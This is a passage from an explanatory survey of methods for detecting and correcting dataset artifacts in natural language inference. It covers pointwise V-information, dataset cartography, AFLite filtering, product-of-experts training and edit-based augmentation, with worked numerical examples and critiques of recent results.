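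Negation is part of the meaning of an individual pair, but it is overrepresented among contradictions because of how people wrote the datasets. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation is correlated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. A correction should therefore keep models from answering "contradiction" based on "not" alone, without teaching them to ignore the word, which would make them worse.

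### Information in a single item

Word counts apply to a whole dataset, while a researcher may want to know which items give their label away. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) introduces a measure for this, pointwise V-information (PVI). The V stands for a family of models, such as all the versions of BERT that training could produce. The researcher trains one model normally and another with the text left blank, so that it learns only how common each label is. For an item with text $x$ and correct label $y$,

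$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 p(y \mid x) - \log_2 p(y \mid \text{blank})$$

The result is in bits. One bit means that the text doubled the model's probability for the correct label, and a negative value means that the text lowered that probability. The average over all items is the dataset's usable information for that family of models.

Training a third model on the hypotheses alone shows how much of the information is available without the premise. Here are two invented items that a model labels equally well from the full pair:

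| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct label, blank input | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Probability from the hypothesis | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Probability from the pair | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Bits from the hypothesis | 1.26 | −1.74 |
| Bits from the pair | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Bits added by the premise | 0.25 | 3.25 |

In the first item, 1.26 of the 1.51 bits are available from the hypothesis alone. In the second, the hypothesis points to the wrong label, and the premise is needed to reach the right one. An accuracy score counts the two items equally. Like any hypothesis-only baseline, the calculation doesn't show whether the model that saw both sentences relied on the hypothesis alone.

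*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* reports that SNLI contains more information usable by BERT than MNLI or CoLA does, and is therefore easier for BERT. The comparison with MNLI is sound, but the difference from CoLA is partly due to how the labels are distributed. CoLA has two labels, one of which covers 70% of the sentences, so even perfect predictions would yield at most about 0.88 bits per item, compared with 1.58 on a dataset with three equally common labels.

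Very low PVI values often indicate wrong labels, and the paper finds some among the hardest items in both SNLI and CoLA. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) calculates PVI by prompting a model instead of training one. One of the hardest CoLA sentences for GPT-3 is "John wrote books", which is labelled unacceptable and has a PVI of −11.3 bits. This means GPT-3 gives the label a probability about 2,500 times lower with the sentence in the prompt than without it. Most English speakers would also call the sentence acceptable. Another hard example is "The harder it has rained, how much faster a flow appears in the river?", which is labelled acceptable and has a PVI of −13.4 bits. That label follows a linguist's subtle judgement, and it is harder to tell whether the label or GPT-3 is wrong.

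All these values depend on the model used to measure them. On datasets such as SNLI, values from different models correlate at 0.75 or higher and agree well with human judgments of difficulty. That correlation is high enough to compare groups of items. But at 0.75, nearly half of the variation in one model's values is unrelated to the other's, so anyone who claims that a particular item gives its label away should name the model they used.

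### Mapping items by how a model learns them

*Dataset Cartography* (2020) sorts items by a model's predictions for them during training. After each pass through the training data, the researcher records the probability the model gives each item's official label. The mean of these probabilities shows how confident the model was in the label, and their standard deviation shows how much that confidence varied between passes. The figures below are invented.

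| Probability after each of five passes | Mean | Standard deviation | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| 0.30, 0.80, 0.40, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.23 | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.03 | Hard to learn |

Four datasets gave similar maps with RoBERTa as the model. Hard-to-learn items were often mislabeled. Ambiguous items were the most useful for reaching a high score, while easy ones helped training get started.

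This procedure seems to find surface cues, although no step in it looks for them. Gardner and colleagues applied their z-test to SNLI's ambiguous items and to a random sample of the same size. Far fewer words passed the threshold among the ambiguous items, which had fewer weak associations as well as fewer strong ones. This suggests that many easy items are easy because of their wording, but it can't show that this is true of any particular item, because a plain, fair inference is also easy to learn.

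### Filtering out the easy items

AFLite, a method that *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a dataset of pronoun puzzles, deletes items that a simple classifier can solve. RoBERTa first turns each item into a list of numbers. In the version that *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) describes, the rest works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier on a random part of the items, and use it to label the others.
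2. Repeat this 20 times with different random parts.
3. For each item, divide the number of correct predictions by the number of predictions.
4. Delete the items that score above 0.8.

An item that was left out of training 12 times and labelled correctly on 10 of those occasions scores 0.83 and is deleted. With 9 correct labels, it would score 0.75 and stay.

AFLite is attractive because it can remove items with biases that nobody has identified. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) stresses that earlier corrections for NLI dealt only with known biases. However, AFLite assumes that whatever a linear classifier gets right must be an artifact. That would be reasonable if the classifier used word counts, but it uses RoBERTa's representation, which already reflects a good deal of the text's meaning, so some of the deleted items are probably just straightforward.

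Filtering can also remove too much or too little. Nearly every SNLI hypothesis with "nobody" is a contradiction, so a filter could remove almost all of them, leaving the word nearly absent from the training data. In SEA-NLI, a strong length cue remained after filtering. Filtered datasets also don't stay hard. Schwartz and Stanovsky list several that lasted only a year or two, including αNLI, where the first baseline scored 69% and a later model 92%. They take this as a sign that larger models find subtler cues, though the larger models may also have been better at the task.

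### Training against a biased model

Instead of deleting items, researchers can keep them all and change how a model learns from them. In a product of experts, they first train a biased model that can use only the cues, for instance by giving it only the hypotheses. They then train the main model jointly with it, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label:

$$p(y) \propto p_{\text{main}}(y) \times p_{\text{biased}}(y)$$

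At test time, they use the main model alone. Suppose the main model starts with a third for each label. If the biased model gives the correct label 0.80, the product is also 0.80, the error is small (−ln 0.80 = 0.22) and the item does little to teach the main model the cue. If the biased model gives 0.80 to a wrong label and 0.10 to the correct one, the error is about ten times as large (−ln 0.10 = 2.30). The main model therefore learns most from the items in which the cue misleads. Zhang and colleagues' weights for QQP serve the same purpose but are based on counts instead of a biased model.

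Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, applied product-of-experts training to ELECTRA, a small relative of BERT, on SNLI. Accuracy hardly changed, at 89.1% compared with 89.3% for ordinary training, but the share of items on which the main model agreed with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%.

There are several reasons to be careful with this result. In spite of its name, the method multiplies each item's error by a weight that depends on $c$, the highest probability the biased model gives to any label:

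$$w = \frac{1}{c^{1.5} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Both cases in the example above have $c$ = 0.80, so both get a weight of 1.4. The method thus plays down the items that contradict a cue as much as those that confirm it, and the former are the ones a model needs in order to unlearn the cue.

The biased model also seems to have been weak. Mathew gives its accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. The higher figure can't be right for these results, because two models that are right on 57.7% and 89.1% of the items must both be right on at least 46.8%, and so can't agree on only 45.0%. At 45.8%, the biased model is more than 20 points less accurate than the hypothesis-only classifiers that Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues trained on SNLI, and must have missed most of the cues. A main model that was always right would agree with it on 45.8%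 of the items, so there was little agreement left to remove, and removing it gives no evidence about cues that the biased model missed.

On 150 test items with both negation and high word overlap, the new model scored 82.7% and the ordinary one 78.9%. The difference is about six items and could be due to chance. Both models still had trouble with numbers and double negation, and Mathew didn't test them on HANS.

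### Training on edited items

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports HANS results for several corrections. Its main method trains a model on edited items so that it learns to ignore whatever the edits change. A language model, Qwen2.5 7B, rewrote MNLI pairs under twelve instructions, such as adding a negation, lengthening the hypothesis or raising the word overlap, while keeping the label. A separate NLI model discarded rewrites that seemed to have changed the label.

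The table compares BERT models trained in different ways, with results averaged over three runs. As with McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's results, $k$ is the share of HANS answers that a model appears to have worked out, rather than guessed with a bias towards "entailment". The last column gives the share of answers that changed when an MNLI pair was reworded but kept its label.

| Training | MNLI | HANS, rules work | HANS, rules fail | $k$ | Answers changed |
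|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 98.0 | 20.0 | 18 | 10.9 |
| All twelve edits | 84.5 | 97.7 | 31.7 | 29 | 8.8 |
| Edits chosen from the model's mistakes | 84.5 | 98.7 | 26.9 | 26 | 10.8 |
| Product of experts, cue named in advance | 83.3 | 81.1 | 58.5 | 40 | 11.8 |
| Product of experts, weak model finds the cue | 82.5 | 90.3 | 29.3 | 20 | 12.6 |
| Extra weight on early mistakes | 79.7 | 82.8 | 33.8 | 17 | 15.2 |

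The product of experts does best on HANS when the researcher specifies the overlap features for the biased model. When a weak model learns the cue on its own instead, accuracy rises by 9 points where the rules fail but drops by 8 where they work. Most of the apparent gain comes from answering "entailment" less often, and $k$ barely changes. Giving extra weight to the items that a model got wrong early in training has the same defect, and lowers the MNLI score by 5 points.

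Both products of experts also made BERT change its answers more often when only the wording changed. Training on all twelve edits made it do so less often and did not lower its MNLI score. But the test for these changes uses the same twelve kinds of edit as the training, so it favours this method.

Alavi uses the term "Whac-a-Mole" effect for cases where removing one shortcut makes a model worse elsewhere. In one experiment, a program chose the kinds of edit one at a time. The first kind lengthened the hypothesis, and after training on examples edited this way, BERT's overall HANS accuracy fell from 59.0% to 56.6%. With six kinds of edit, accuracy rose to 62.3%.

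Simple addition shows how this can happen. Suppose a model adds up evidence for a label, with 1.4 points from the meaning, 2.9 from hypothesis length and 2.0 from word overlap. These are the totals for an item in which overlap points to the wrong label and length to the right one:

| Shortcuts removed | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 + 2.9 − 2.0 = 2.3 | Right |
| Length | 1.4 − 2.0 = −0.6 | Wrong |
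| Length and overlap | 1.4 | Right |

The length cue had masked the harm from the overlap cue. Alavi proves for a simplified model that removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst-affected group of items, though accuracy on other groups can fall. A researcher who checks a correction on only one challenge set could miss such a drop.

Automatic discovery failed on the two best-known cues in MNLI. A language model compared pairs that BERT labelled confidently with pairs it got wrong, and proposed differences to test in order to choose edits. Almost all the proposals that passed concerned style, such as "Sentence complexity and structure", and none concerned word overlap. The language model read whole pairs, and a program counted words and two-word phrases in single sentences, but neither detected how the premise and hypothesis relate.

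The word counts showed a clear difference in negation. In one run, 46% of the hypotheses in confidently labelled contradictions contained "no", compared with 4% in the difficult ones. But the language model mostly described this difference as one of style. When it did propose negation as a cue, a later step rejected the proposal. In one run, a filter classed negation as part of the content, and in another, the effect was too weak to pass the significance test. In a later variant that used only the word counts, negation passed that test in all three runs but failed the final check, because a second NLI model rejected 8–12% of the negation edits. The filter and the final check worked as intended, because negation is necessary to the meaning of many pairs. A method that allows only harmless edits therefore cannot treat it as simply a false cue.

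Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest avoiding the problem by no longer training models on large labelled datasets. One of Alavi's results supports this. Qwen2.5 7B, prompted without examples, scored 73.8% on matched MNLI items, almost 11 points less than BERT. On HANS, it scored 88.9% where the rules fail and 75.5% where they work, which makes its $k$ 64%. This is a single run of one model with one prompt, but it confirms that a model can do worse than BERT on MNLI yet be much less prone to the overlap shortcut.
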